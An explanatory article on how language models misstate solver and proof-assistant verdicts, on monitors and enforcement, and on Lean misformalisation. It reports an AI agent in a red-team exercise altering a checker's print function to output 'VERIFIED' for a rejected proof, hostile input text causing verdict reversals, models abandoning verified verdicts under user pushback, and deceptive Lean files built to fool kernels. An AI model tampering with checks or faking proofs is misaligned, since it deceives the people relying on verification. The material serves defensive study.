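# When a language model restates a verified result: which guarantees survive, and which restatements can be checked

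## What can be lost when a model restates a verified result?

A verified result is an answer that comes with a guarantee, which is a precise claim about the answer together with the conditions under which the claim holds. For example, a SAT solver decides whether any combination of true and false values satisfies a logical formula, a proof assistant such as Lean checks proofs written in a formal language, and an evaluation script runs an AI system on a fixed set of tasks and counts the successes. The *trusted component* is the part of a system whose output carries the guarantee, and the *verdict* is that output before anyone rephrases it.

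Few people read verdicts directly. A solver prints one word and a formal proof can run to millions of lines, but the person who asked the question wants an answer in ordinary language, which a language model increasingly writes. This text, whether a sentence or a whole paper, is a *restatement*. It is *faithful* if it claims no more than the verdict supports and keeps the conditions that matter to the reader. The second requirement is needed because a text can be accurate word for word and still mislead. In *SoK*, a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues (2026) accept as a limit on their field that readers infer more than the premises support and that logical soundness does not extend to those inferences.

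### From question to sentence

Huang and Deng (2026), in *Analyzing the Narration Gap in LLM-Solver Loops*, divide the process into three steps. Suppose an engineer wants to know whether two traffic lights at a crossing can ever be green together. First, a language model formalises the question, translating it from ordinary language into a formula that is true exactly when the controller reaches a state where both are green. Then the solver decides the formula and returns "unsatisfiable", meaning that no such state exists. Finally, a language model narrates the result, telling the engineer that the lights can never both be green.

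In the paper's notation, a question *q* becomes a formula φ, the solver returns a verdict *v*, and the model produces an answer *a*. A fixed rule ρ turns the verdict into a conclusion about the property the engineer cares about. Because the formula describes a violation, ρ maps "unsatisfiable" to "the property holds" and "satisfiable" to "the property fails". This mapping is easy to reverse by mistake because "unsatisfiable" sounds like bad news. Formalisation is faithful when φ gets the same verdict as the formula the user meant. Narration is faithful when the conclusion in *a* equals ρ(*v*).

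Researchers have studied the first two steps at length. Huang and Deng point out that earlier pipelines pairing a language model with a solver scored only the final answer and assumed that any remaining errors came from formalisation. Their own definition of faithful narration is narrow, since it has only two values, holds and fails. A sentence that states the right conclusion but omits a condition still satisfies it.

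### A formula small enough to check by hand

The formula (x or y) and not-x and not-y is unsatisfiable because it is false under all four assignments of true and false to x and y. If x is true, not-x is false whatever y is, which covers two of the assignments. If x is false and y is true, not-y is false. If both are false, (x or y) is false.

Checking every case quickly becomes impractical, since ten variables give 1,024 cases and three hundred give more cases than there are atoms in the observable universe. If a formula is satisfiable, the solver can avoid this by returning a satisfying assignment, which anyone can check by substituting it into the formula. An "unsatisfiable" answer has no such assignment to check, as Philipp (2026) explains in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*. It needs a *certificate*, which is data that lets a simple program confirm the answer without trusting whoever produced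 it. *Efficient Certified RAT Verification* (2016) introduced a certificate format, LRAT, in which each step of a refutation includes hints about which parts of the formula to use, and in what order. The formula above needs only one step. Its hints list not-x, which makes x false, then (x or y), which forces y to be true, then not-y, which forbids it. Because the checking program follows these hints instead of searching, it can be small enough for someone to prove it correct.

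Philipp used AI agents to build formally verified checkers and, in testing, found soundness defects in five solvers and three existing proof checkers. One of the existing checkers accepted an invalid proof that (x or y) and (not-x or y) has no solution, although setting y to true solves it.

The checker reads only the formula and the certificate, so the check would still pass if the sentence shown to the user were replaced by its opposite. Even the code that prints the verdict can fall outside the guarantee. In a red-team exercise on Philipp's checkers, an AI agent altered the small function that prints the result. The altered program still passed formal verification, but under a certain setting it printed "VERIFIED" for a proof it had rejected. Philipp fixed this by freezing the printing code, so that any change to it raises an alarm. The same fix isn't available when a language model writes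 a new paragraph for each reader, because there is no fixed text to freeze.

The guarantee can also fail at the input. One solver that Philipp tested ignored some commands in its input file and produced a valid refutation of a different problem from the one it was given. In his words, "A proof certifies the solver's reading of the input." Kekatos and colleagues argue that a mistranslated question with a valid certificate is worse than no certificate, because it survives scrutiny that a prediction without a certificate would not.

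Huang and Deng use the same three-part formula to show how narration can misstate a result. The sentence "No choice of true or false for x and y satisfies the formula" is faithful, while "The formula is satisfiable" is false. The error is harder to detect in "The solver returned 'unsatisfiable', but the formula is satisfiable", which quotes the verdict correctly but then contradicts it. A monitor that compares only the quoted verdict with the real one misses this error. Huang and Deng prove that complete detection requires comparing the conclusion itself with the verdict.

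A restatement can also keep the right conclusion but give the wrong reason, as in "The formula is unsatisfiable because x and y cannot both be true." If that were the only constraint, setting x true and y false would satisfy it. The formula is unsatisfiable because it requires at least one of x and y to be true and also requires each to be false. Comparing only the conclusions would miss this error, and anyone who applied the same reasoning to another formula could reach a wrong conclusion.

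### Five kinds of error

A slightly richer verdict brings out the range. Suppose a solver has established that a login protocol admits no attack of at most 20 steps in the symbolic model, an idealisation in which attackers cannot break the encryption itself. A restatement can go wrong in these ways:

- *Reversal*: it asserts the opposite of the verdict. "The analysis found an attack."
- *Dropped condition*: it omits something the verdict depends on. "No attack on the protocol exists."
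- *Widened claim*: it covers more than the trusted component examined. "The company's login page is secure."
- *Added detail*: it includes a specific that nothing in the verdict supports. "No attack exists, because the server changes its key at every step."
- *Lost uncertainty*: it presents an open or approximate result as settled. The solver runs out of time and returns "unknown"; the user reads "The protocol passed the check."

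Dropping a condition also makes a claim broader, so the second and third kinds can be hard to tell apart. The difference is that a dropped condition can be fixed by restoring the missing words, in this case "of at most 20 steps, in the symbolic model". No added condition would fix the sentence about the login page, because the solver never received the page's code.

Reversal is the most alarming error and, when nobody interferes, apparently the rarest. With neutral prompts Huang and Deng counted 4 reversed conclusions in 240 answers, all from one model. (They tested five small open models on a yes-or-no question, which is about as easy as restating gets. Planted text in the model's input made reversals common.)

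Losses of scope are far more frequent. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 model-written summaries with the original scientific texts. One trial found that weekly dulaglutide, at either of two doses, controlled blood sugar better than placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, but had no effect on body mass index. A Llama model's summary called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients. This one sentence contains several of the five errors. It omits the doses, the comparison with placebo, the 26 weeks and the lack of effect on body mass index, and it adds a claim of safety that the trial's conclusion doesn't make.

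The odds of a broadened conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries of medical articles as in experts' summaries of the same articles. Some of these cases are mild, since changing the past tense to the present was enough to count. The Claude models' summaries did not differ significantly from the original abstracts, and all the models tested are now old.

*Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (Zyskind, 2026) suggests that newer models still have this problem. Zyskind took 40 research questions from newly accepted conference papers and asked six frontier systems whether anyone had studied them. When forced to choose yes or no, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra correctly classified 98% as unstudied, but its ordinary answers said so plainly for only 8%. Most of the rest hedged, partly because they overstated what earlier papers had covered. Three of the systems claimed 43 times that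 a cited paper nearly answered the question. Of those claims, 34 were wrong, and the models rejected 31 of the 34 when asked to check the papers separately. Across 22 models, the more capable ones judged more accurately but had larger gaps between their judgments and their prose (a correlation of 0.81 between capability and the gap). The experiment used the models' own judgments, which carry no guarantee, but it does test whether a correct answer survives being written up, and greater capability did not help.

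### What each guarantee is worth

How much a restatement can lose depends on how much the verdict established. This section also covers two more settings. Interpretability researchers study a neural network through its *activations*, the lists of numbers it computes at each layer for each token (a word or piece of a word). In a debate protocol, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a judge picks the winner.

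| Setting | Verdict | What the guarantee covers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solver with certificate | "Satisfiable" or "unsatisfiable" | The formula, as the checker reads it | Whether the formula expresses the question |
| Proof assistant | Acceptance of a formal proof | The formal statement follows from the stated axioms and definitions | Whether the English theorem and explanation match |
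| Interpretability measurement | An activation | These are the numbers the network computed | What the numbers mean |
| Debate | The judge's decision | The honest side wins, given assumptions about debaters and judge | Whether those assumptions hold |
| Evaluation script | A score | Performance on these tasks under this grading rule | Performance anywhere else |

The proof assistant's row is the strongest. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, describes a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. In Lean, a small program called the kernel checks whether a proof is valid. The kernel has had bugs, and Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, describes a short spike of them in 2026, once AI models became good at finding them. Lean's developers and users responded with more independent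 checkers, 36 by Breitner's count. Breitner wrote one that is itself formally verified, and mathematicians used it in November to check the AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis. He reports never having seen an AI agent try to exploit a kernel bug unless someone had asked it to. After several independent checks, very little doubt remains about a kernel's verdict.

Calling several results "verified" loses information when their guarantees differ. Anyone with the same network and input can recompute an activation exactly, but the measurement does not verify an interpretation such as "the model is thinking about deception." An evaluation script's arithmetic is also beyond dispute, but the step from a score to a general ability is an inference from a sample. A debate verdict has the weakest guarantee of the three because it holds only under certain conditions, and whether real models and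 judges meet them is an empirical question.

### The text the reader relies on

A text serves as a restatement when readers trust it because a different text was verified, even if it was written first. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) reports that the proof of the Riemann hypothesis took the form of roughly 17 million lines of Lean with a short explanatory note. There the note is plainly the restatement. In other cases, an English paper exists first and a model later translates it into Lean. If a reader then believes the paper because "it was checked in Lean", the paper is serving as a restatement, since the kernel checked only the Lean translation. A mathematician who checks the English argument line by line does not rely on the kernel.

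In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue that the Lean code for OpenAI's September result on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow establishes the formal theorem, but that the lemmas and arguments of the English paper could still be wrong. The theorem concerns the equations with an external force, which Liu distinguishes from the harder unforced problem that carries the Millennium Prize. The English paper's title, *Finite time blowup for Navier–Stokes*, leaves out the force, which makes that condition easy to lose.

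Sometimes it is the reader who takes a verified result to cover more than it does. The Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) recounts that OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October, about 45% of them with some Lean code. According to a passage of that post quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026), for around 38 of 290 theorems the accompanying code does not state the paper's main theorem. One of those papers announces a proof of Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never claimed that the code proved the conjecture, but a reader who sees the code alongside the paper can easily assume that it does.

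More checking of the formal proofs does not help here. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* describes a small website whose maintainers ran the 26 Lean files behind its pages through six kernels. Every kernel accepted every file, but thirteen statements on the pages claimed more than the files proved. The maintainers found them by checking whether each file stated the same thing as its page, which a kernel does not check.

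## When the answer follows mechanically from the verdict, can the error be removed?

Philipp's fix, freezing the code that prints the result, works only when the text is fixed. If a solver's verdict settles a yes-or-no question, an ordinary program can look up the answer and print a prewritten sentence. Huang and Deng prove that this removes every reversal, provided the formula expresses the question. They also prove that a monitor can catch every reversal only in cases where printing a prewritten answer would also work.

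### SAT and SMT solvers

A SAT solver's variables are either true or false, but many practical questions also involve numbers, lists or text. An SMT ("satisfiability modulo theories") solver, such as Microsoft's Z3, handles these too by combining the search over true and false values with the rules of arithmetic and of other common kinds of data.

AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* describes a commercial Amazon service that uses SMT solvers to check chatbot answers against company policies. One of its sample rules makes a full-time employee with more than 12 months of service eligible for parental leave. Suppose an employee works full-time and has served 18 months. To check whether she is eligible, a program gives the solver the rule, these two facts and the statement that she is *not* eligible. Since 18 is more than 12, the rule makes her eligible, contradicting that statement.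 The solver therefore returns "unsat" (unsatisfiable), which proves that she is eligible.

The program has to add the opposite of the claim. If it added the claim itself, the solver would return "sat", which shows only that eligibility is compatible with the facts. It would also return "sat" for an employee whose length of service nobody has recorded. Ganguly, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Sequent-Prover*, warn that a language model using a solver this way may be verifying only consistency. The rule ρ, which turns a verdict into a conclusion, therefore has to match how the formula encodes the question, and whoever writes the formula should define ρ at the same time.

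### The steps between question and answer

Huang and Deng describe the loop between model and solver as a chain of four operations:

- *Formalisation*, F, turns the question *q* into a formula φ.
- *Decision*, D, turns φ into a verdict *v* and a certificate *c*.
- The *checker*, χ, reads φ, *v* and *c*, and accepts or rejects the verdict.
- *Narration*, N, turns the accepted verdict into the answer *a*. A language model does this, and its input may contain other text besides the verdict.

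The answer contains a quoted verdict, *v′*, and a conclusion, *e*. In "The solver returned 'unsatisfiable', so the lights can never both be green", the quoted verdict comes before the comma and the conclusion after it.

The theory assumes that the decision procedure is sound and complete, meaning that its verdicts are right and it always reaches one. The checker makes soundness easier to accept, since a wrong verdict from a faulty solver should fail the check. The result about the whole chain also assumes that the formalisation is faithful.

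The checker accepted *v*, so *v* is the true verdict on φ. Because the formalisation is faithful, applying ρ to the true verdict gives the right answer to the user's question. That answer is therefore ρ(*v*). The user reads it if and only if *e* = ρ(*v*), so any remaining error comes from narration.

### What a monitor has to read

A monitor is a program that inspects the answer before the user sees it and raises an alarm if it finds an error. Suppose the true verdict on the traffic lights is "unsat", which means they can never both be green. The model's answer can take four forms. The last three columns show how three simple monitors, each comparing different things, respond to each form.

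| Quoted verdict | Conclusion | Quoted verdict with true verdict | Quoted verdict with conclusion | True verdict with conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsat | Never both green | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Sat | Can both be green | Alarm | Pass | Alarm |
| Unsat | Can both be green | Pass | Alarm | Alarm |
| Sat | Never both green | Alarm | Alarm | Pass |

The two answers that conclude "can both be green" are reversals. A monitor that ignores the conclusion cannot distinguish the faithful answer from the reversal that has a correct quotation, because the two differ only in their conclusions. It must either miss all such reversals or raise false alarms on faithful answers.

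A monitor that reads the answer but not the true verdict misses a different class of errors. If an answer wrongly reports "sat" and concludes that both lights can be green, the monitor cannot detect the error, because a faithful model would write the same answer if the true verdict were "sat".

So a monitor that catches every reversal without false alarms needs both the true verdict and the conclusion. These two are also enough, since it only has to check whether *e* = ρ(*v*). The last answer in the table passes this check because it reaches the right conclusion, even though it misquotes the verdict. If the quotation also matters, the monitor can compare it with the true verdict.

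### Printing the answer instead

Perfect detection is possible exactly when a program can compute the right answer from the verdict. Given a perfect monitor, a program can run it on the true verdict paired with each possible conclusion and print the only conclusion it doesn't flag, which must be the right answer, so the model's conclusion is unnecessary. Conversely, a program that can compute the right answer from the verdict can detect every reversal by comparing the model's conclusion with its own.

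This condition fails when two situations produce the same verdict but require different answers. A rule based only on the verdict gives the same answer in both, so it will always be wrong in one of them. Huang and Deng conclude that in such cases no defence applied to the output can guarantee a reversal rate below 100%.

When the answer follows mechanically from the verdict *v*, the recommended fix is *enforcement*, which means discarding the model's conclusion and printing ρ(*v*), the answer that *v* determines. This makes the reversal rate zero whatever the model wrote. Faithful answers stay the same because they already stated ρ(*v*).

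A printed sentence can prevent some of the other errors too. For the login protocol, someone who knows what the solver examined can write "No attack of at most 20 steps exists in the symbolic model" once, and the conditions will appear every time. A separate sentence for "unknown" keeps a timeout from being reported as a pass. Because the text is fixed, Philipp's method of freezing the printing code also works here.

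The guarantee covers only the printed sentence. If the interface also shows the model's own paragraph, that paragraph can still contradict the sentence, and a reader may find the longer text more convincing. If the conclusion must be certain, the interface should either leave the paragraph out or clearly label it as unverified.

Huang and Deng suggest that people check whether the formula expresses the original question. They advise against replacing the model with a person who rereads the certificate, because the checker has already done that work.

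### Four reversals in 240 answers

Enforcement is worthwhile only if models do reverse verdicts. Huang and Deng measured this with small formulas. To make a satisfiable formula, they chose a hidden assignment and drew random clauses (short "or" statements), skipping any that the assignment violated. To make an unsatisfiable one, they took a few clauses that contradict each other and added random clauses over the remaining variables. Z3 decided whether each formula was satisfiable. A separate check then substituted the satisfying assignment into the formula or, for "unsat", tried every assignment, which is practical with only 8 or 10 variables.

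Five open models reported the results: Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-3-12B, Qwen-2.5-14B, gpt-oss-20B and DeepSeek-R1-8B. The number before the "B" in each name is the model's size in billions of parameters. Each prompt contained the question, the formula, the verified verdict and the rule ρ, written out in full. The model had to explain the result and end with the verdict and the conclusion on separate lines.

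All 4 reversals in the 240 neutral answers (1.7%) came from Llama. If each model contributed an equal share of the answers, Llama reversed 4 of its 48, or about 8%, and the other four models reversed none. A model with no reversals in 48 answers could still have a true error rate of up to about 6%, so we can't conclude from this experiment that the other four are safe.

The rate was also low because nobody disagreed with the verdict. In a separate test with 40 runs per model and condition, the user objected that a hand calculation had given the opposite result. Llama then contradicted the verified verdict in 62% of runs, Qwen in 23% and Gemma in 17%, while gpt-oss never did. Ordinary users voice such doubts, so this matters even without an attacker. Huang and Deng left DeepSeek-R1 out of this test because it kept trying to solve the formula itself instead of reporting the verdict, and usually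 reached the ten-minute limit.

When the input contained hostile text, the models reversed the conclusion in 61% of runs, and a stricter prompt reduced this to 14%. In both conditions, about half of the outputs with a reversed conclusion still quoted the verdict correctly, so a monitor that compares only verdicts would miss them.

Enforcement would have prevented all of these reversals. It doesn't require estimating how often a model errs, and it works equally well whether the error comes from an attacker, a mistaken user or a weak model.

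### How far the result reaches

The measured rates are weak evidence about the strongest current systems. The largest model tested had 20 billion parameters, and Huang and Deng deliberately excluded frontier models, partly because their outputs vary from run to run. The theorems, however, require no assumption about the model's size or skill.

The prompt also supplied the verdict and the rule for interpreting it, so a model only had to copy the verdict and apply the rule. Models can go wrong in more ways when they reason about the problem themselves and consult a tool along the way. *When to Trust Tools?* (Xu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) studied open models of 4 to 32 billion parameters that solve mathematics problems by writing and running code. One problem was to find the square of the smallest distance between the origin and the curve y = x²/2 − 9. The code returned the correct value, 17,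 but the model answered 18, the result of its own reasoning.

Xu and colleagues examined the wrong answers of four models on four sets of problems. In each of the sixteen combinations, the model had ignored a correct tool result in at least 15% of its errors. This is a share of errors, not of all answers, so it isn't directly comparable with the 1.7%. The setting also differs. Code can run without fitting the problem, so a model is sometimes right to overrule its output. Still, the models ignored correct results even though no hostile text was involved.

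Huang and Deng scored only the final two lines and ignored the explanation above them, consistent with their narrow definition of faithful narration. *ToolHACE* (Ivanov, Pletenev and colleagues, 2026) classifies errors in answers written after a correct tool call. Besides contradicting the tool's output, a model can add unsupported material, omit something the user asked for, or offer an action that none of its tools can perform. Even perfect enforcement of a yes or no does not prevent these errors in any text that the model still writes.

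The assumption that the formalisation is faithful matters most. Suppose the formula leads to the right verdict for 90% of questions, and narration independently reverses 1.7% of answers. Users then read the right conclusion about 88.6% of the time, including the rare cases in which a reversal cancels a wrong verdict. Enforcement raises the figure to 90%, but the other 10% of answers are still wrong and are now stated in confident, fixed wording.

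The real losses can be much larger. Lahiri (2026), in *Neuro-Formal Verification*, tested an AI agent paired with a program verifier on 103 correct Python programs and 103 buggy ones. Without safeguards on the translation, the agent "proved" 98% of each group, so printing the verdicts exactly would have certified nearly every buggy program.

Agreement between verdicts is no evidence of a good translation. *Beyond Solver Verdicts* (2026) gives the example of a formula that stays satisfiable after someone changes ">" to "<".

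### Answers with more than two values

Huang and Deng's theorems need an answer that a program can compute from the verdict, but they don't need the answer to be yes or no. This matters because real questions often have other outcomes. Ganguly and colleagues call the solver up to three times for each claim: on the premises alone, on the premises with the claim, and on the premises with its opposite. Applied to the parental leave rule, the calls give these results:

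| Facts and claim | Rule and facts alone | With the claim | With its opposite | Answer to print |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-time, 18 months; "she is eligible" | Sat | Sat | Unsat | Yes |
| Full-time, 18 months; "she is not eligible" | Sat | Unsat | Sat | No |
| Full-time, length of service unknown; "she is eligible" | Sat | Sat | Sat | The facts do not settle it |
| Full-time and also part-time; any claim | Unsat | Unsat | Unsat | The facts contradict each other |

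The program should first test whether the premises contradict each other. If they do, adding the negation of any claim produces "unsat", so a program that tested only the negated claim would answer "yes" to every question.

Ganguly and colleagues use a fifth status, unresolved, for cases where the solver times out, returns "unknown" or cannot read the formula. Such cases are common. Before further training, 41% of solver calls by the smallest model in their experiments ended in an error because its formulas were faulty, although a model can repair a formula and try again. A rule that allowed only "yes" and "no" would have to assign one of those answers to each unresolved case.

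Program verifiers require similar care, because failing to find a proof does not show that a program is wrong. Lahiri gives the example of a function that should add 1 to every number in a list and then take the average. A buggy version adds 1 only once, to the total. If the verifier cannot prove this version correct, it should report "unresolved". To report a bug, Lahiri's system must find a specific input and prove that the program fails on it. For example, given the list [0, 0], the buggy version returns 1/2 instead of 1.

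Some early systems separated answers that a program can look up from answers that a model has to write. *Logic-LM* (Pan, Albalak and colleagues, 2023) used a fixed rule to turn "entailment" into "true", and an interpreter based on a language model for richer results. In one puzzle the solver returned "convertible: 1, tractor: 2, minivan: 3", and the interpreter had to produce "the convertible is the oldest". A fixed rule can print this sentence too, but only if someone recorded during formalisation that position 1 means the oldest, because the solver's output doesn't contain that information.

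### "Why?" and "What follows for me?"

The formulas "(x or y) and not-x and not-y" and "z and not-z" both have the verdict "unsat", but for different reasons. A rule whose only input is the verdict therefore cannot state the correct reason for each. The same argument limits enforcement in general.

The program can give more detail by using the solver to find a *minimal unsatisfiable core*, a set of constraints that contradict each other but stop doing so if any one of them is removed. A simple way to find one is to remove each constraint in turn, call the solver again, and put the constraint back only if the rest can now be satisfied. For (x or y) and not-x and not-y, the core contains all three parts, because removing any one of them leaves a formula with a solution. The program can then print "These three requirements cannot all be met" followed by the list, which avoids the false explanation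 that x and y cannot both be true.

*Why Not?* (Khan, 2026) applies this idea to scheduling satellites that photograph the Earth. If an operator asks why the schedule leaves out an order, the program forces the order in and computes a core. Each constraint carries a label that operators understand, such as storage, deadline or downlink (the transmission of data to the ground). The explanation might be that the order needs a certain pass over the target, which overlaps with a pass that serves another order. If the order would fit but the solver chose others, the program reports which orders would have to be dropped and how much value the schedule would lose. For "what if" questions, it looks for the smallest change that makes the order possible, then solves the whole problem again to confirm that the change works.

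On one small test schedule, all 15 constraints cited in Khan's explanations were genuine causes, and all 7 suggested changes worked. A comparison method that explained the schedule afterwards, without using the solver's model, gave reasons that were not causes in 29% of cases and missed some of the causes whenever an order had several. The test is too small to establish general rates, but the difference clearly arises because Khan's explanations come from the same constraints that produced the schedule.

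A core can also help a language model stick to a correct verdict. *From Errors to Proofs* (2026) argues that a model told only that the solver found no solution is likely to abandon the answer "infeasible", even when that answer is correct. A core names the conflicting constraints, so the model can check whether each one belongs in the problem.

A formula can contain several independent conflicts, as it would if someone joined the two formulas above with "and". Printing one core then gives a true reason but not the only one, so the problem will still be impossible after a user removes that conflict. A core also shows which constraints conflict but not how the contradiction arises. Khan allows a language model or another presentation layer to reword the explanation but not to add claims. The solver cannot enforce this, so free rewording brings back the narration problem.

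The answer to "What follows for me?" usually depends on facts that the solver never received. Engineers at two crossings might submit the same controller design and get the same verdict, "unsat". If the installed software matches the design at one crossing but is an older version at the other, "Can I switch the lights on?" has different answers, so no rule based only on the verdict can answer it. Adding the software version to the formula would help, but the engineer would still have to know which facts matter and whether they are true.

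AWS offers a partial solution by recommending an action for each of seven result types. If the policy rules prove the claim, the application can show the chatbot's answer. If they contradict it, the application should block or rewrite the answer. If the facts leave the claim open, the service returns one scenario where the claim is true and one where it is false. Comparing the two can reveal what information is missing, such as an employee's length of service. A program can choose how to respond to each result without a language model, because the choice depends only on the result type.

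Even here, a positive result covers only what the service translated. AWS gives the example of a student who writes, "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note". If the policy has no variable for whether a note is genuine, the service may find the claim valid. It will probably list "fake doctor's note" among the parts it could not translate, and an application can show that list next to the result. But the list may be incomplete, because language models do the translating.

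## Does the English theorem say what the proof assistant checked?

Mathematicians who use a proof assistant face the same translation problem as a company that checks a chatbot against its policies. A person, or more often now an AI model, has to translate the English theorem into code before software can check it. In mathematics the checking is close to perfect, so most of the remaining doubt is about the translation.

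### What Lean checks

Here is a complete theorem in Lean:

`theorem small_sum : 2 + 2 = 4 := rfl`

The *statement* is between the colon and `:=`, and the *proof* comes after `:=`. This proof is a single word, `rfl`, which makes Lean calculate both sides and check that they agree. Longer proofs often use small programs that search for the steps, but the finished proof always goes to the kernel, which accepts or rejects it.

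Every word and symbol in a statement gets its meaning from a definition. A theorem about primes depends on the code that defines "prime", which depends on the code that defines multiplication, and so on. Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library, supplies many of these definitions, and human experts have checked them.

A proof may also rest on *axioms*, which Lean accepts without proof. Ordinary mathematics in Lean needs at most three. The first makes two statements equal if each implies the other, the second makes equivalent objects equal once a definition groups them together, and the third, the axiom of choice, lets a proof pick an element from any non-empty collection. An author can add more axioms, and the file will compile without a warning. The file also compiles if the author writes `sorry` in place of a missing proof, though Lean then gives a warning.

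If the kernel accepts a proof, the formal statement therefore follows from the axioms, given the definitions. The kernel does not check the English sentence. According to *Validating a Lean Proof* in Lean's official manual, The Lean Language Reference, Lean can establish that a statement has a proof, but not that it is the statement anyone intended.

### Four questions about "checked in Lean"

In November 2026 the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, who runs the Xena Project blog, set out four questions to ask when someone announces that Lean has checked a proof. Artificial Wasteland then put them to its own 26 files. In plain terms they are:

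1. Does the Lean statement match the English theorem?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the proof use only the axioms it is supposed to use?
4. Does a second kernel accept it?

(They concern the theorem. Whether the English *argument* matches the formal one, which Bastounis and colleagues dispute for Navier–Stokes, is a separate matter.)

Software can answer the last three, though sometimes only on a powerful machine. Anthropic formalised a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 13 million lines and asked Buzzard to look at it. His own machine ran out of memory, and he declined to make any claims about the code until Anthropic gave him access to a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

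The answers can also go out of date. Under the newest Lean release, two of Artificial Wasteland's files no longer compiled, and eight theorems in the others depended on an axiom that the web pages did not list. A one-line example on the site shows how a theorem can come to depend on a new axiom without anyone editing its proof. The new release proves a routine fact about numbers differently, using the axiom of choice. The theorem's meaning hasn't changed, but the earlier list of its axioms is now wrong.

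Lean's users have several checks available, each aimed at a different fault:

| Check | What it does | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Compiling | Runs Lean on every file | Proofs with errors |
| Printing the axioms | Lists every axiom that a theorem depends on | `sorry` and added axioms |
| Replaying | Sends the finished proof through the kernel again, outside the original build | Code that kept a proof from reaching the kernel |
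| Using other kernels | Checks the same proof with different software | Bugs in the official kernel |
| Comparator | Compares the theorem with a trusted copy of its statement | Proofs of a different statement |

The trusted copy is a *challenge file*, which contains the statement with `sorry` where the proof should go. Rute (2025) explains on the Lean community's forum why AI-written proofs need such a tool. A model could make a proof look convincing with something as simple as contradictory assumptions placed above the theorem. Anything follows from a contradiction, so the kernel accepts the proof, and a reader who looks only at the theorem sees nothing wrong. The manual recommends Comparator for any proof that might be deceptive, including unreviewed AI-generated proofs.

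Even the full set of checks can miss deceptive files. In *What "Lean-Verified" Means, and What It Does Not*, Sonny built six small examples. Five appear to prove that 2 + 2 = 5, and the sixth classifies 1 as prime. Printing the axioms exposed two, and replaying exposed another. The other three tampered with definitions or types, and every kernel accepted them, so only a person reading the definitions would notice.

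### What the new kernels change

In August 2026, Lean's developers published two accounts of bugs in its kernel. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (De Moura, 2026), by Lean's creator and lead designer, describes the response. Since version 4.35.0, a single command exports a project's proofs and rechecks them in a sandbox, and the command's strictest mode runs four additional kernels.

One of these is con-leche, the verified kernel that Breitner built with Claude. It comes with a formal consistency proof, which shows that everything the kernel accepts holds in a model built from set theory. The kernel therefore can't accept a proof of 0 = 1 unless set theory contains a contradiction. This rules out programming mistakes in the kernel, but not in the compiler that turns con-leche into a running program. Lean therefore also ships con-ron, a version written in Rust, which has a different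 compiler. A proof that passes both is wrong only if two unrelated pieces of software share a fault or the consistency proof, which the official Lean kernel checked, contains an error.

Size is now the bigger practical obstacle. De Moura mentions one project of more than 50 million lines and proposals for libraries of over a billion, and writes that the current way of running external kernels will not scale to that size.

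The new kernels make it much safer to believe that a formal statement has a proof, but they don't show that it is the right statement. Even a consistent kernel, which rejects every purported proof of 0 = 1, accepts any valid proof of a theorem that nobody meant to state.

### Misstating Fermat and Goldbach

According to Fermat's Last Theorem, no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number n ≥ 3. Buzzard gives a two-line Lean version that looks right at first glance but is false: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The two lines still compile because Lean lets people write down false statements, but no proof of this statement will compile.

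Goldbach's conjecture holds that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Karazoupis, 2026) deliberately misstates it as the claim that for every even n of at least 6, there are odd primes p and q with (p + q) − n = 0. In ordinary arithmetic, that equation is the same as p + q = n. But Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, so subtraction stops at zero. The primes 3 and 3 therefore work for every such n, because 6 − n is 0 whenever n is at least 6.

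For n = 20, the real conjecture requires two primes that add up to 20, such as 7 and 13, but this proof supplies 3 and 3. Karazoupis tested 999,998 even numbers and found that 3 and 3 had the right sum for only one of them, 6. All six kernel checks accepted the proof. It contains no `sorry` and no added axiom, so printing the axioms would not raise suspicion either.

Both mistakes overlook how Lean treats zero, but only one makes the proof fail. Let S be the intended theorem and S′ the formal statement. A proof of S′ establishes S only if S′ implies S. If S′ is false, every attempt at a proof fails, and someone eventually investigates. If S′ is true but weaker than S, the proof compiles, so nobody has a reason to recheck the statement.

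A successful proof is good evidence against errors that make a theorem false, but almost no evidence against errors that make it easier to prove. The imbalance gets worse when an AI writes both the statement and the proof and revises them until Lean accepts them, because the AI has to keep revising a false statement but can stop once an error makes the statement provable.

### Code for a different theorem

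Sometimes the code states a different theorem from the paper's. OpenAI's October release is the largest example so far. For about 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code (about 13%), the code does not state the paper's main theorem. Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), an essay by the mathematician Benjamin Friedman, dates the release to October 6 and reports that OpenAI's models spent an average of three hours on each result.

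In the Lech case, the code proves a corollary that Buzzard calls an impressive achievement in its own right. He has the impression that OpenAI published while some of the formalisations were incomplete.

The other 87% are not necessarily faithful. Buzzard writes that for many of the papers, nobody has yet worked through all four questions, although he has no reason to expect the tests to fail. But in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (2026), Avigad, Buzzard and five other mathematicians, all experienced with formal proofs, report that many of the English and Lean versions "diverge in subtle or significant ways". Still, having the code is better than not having it. OpenAI has retracted three of the papers because of a sign error, and none of the three came with Lean code.

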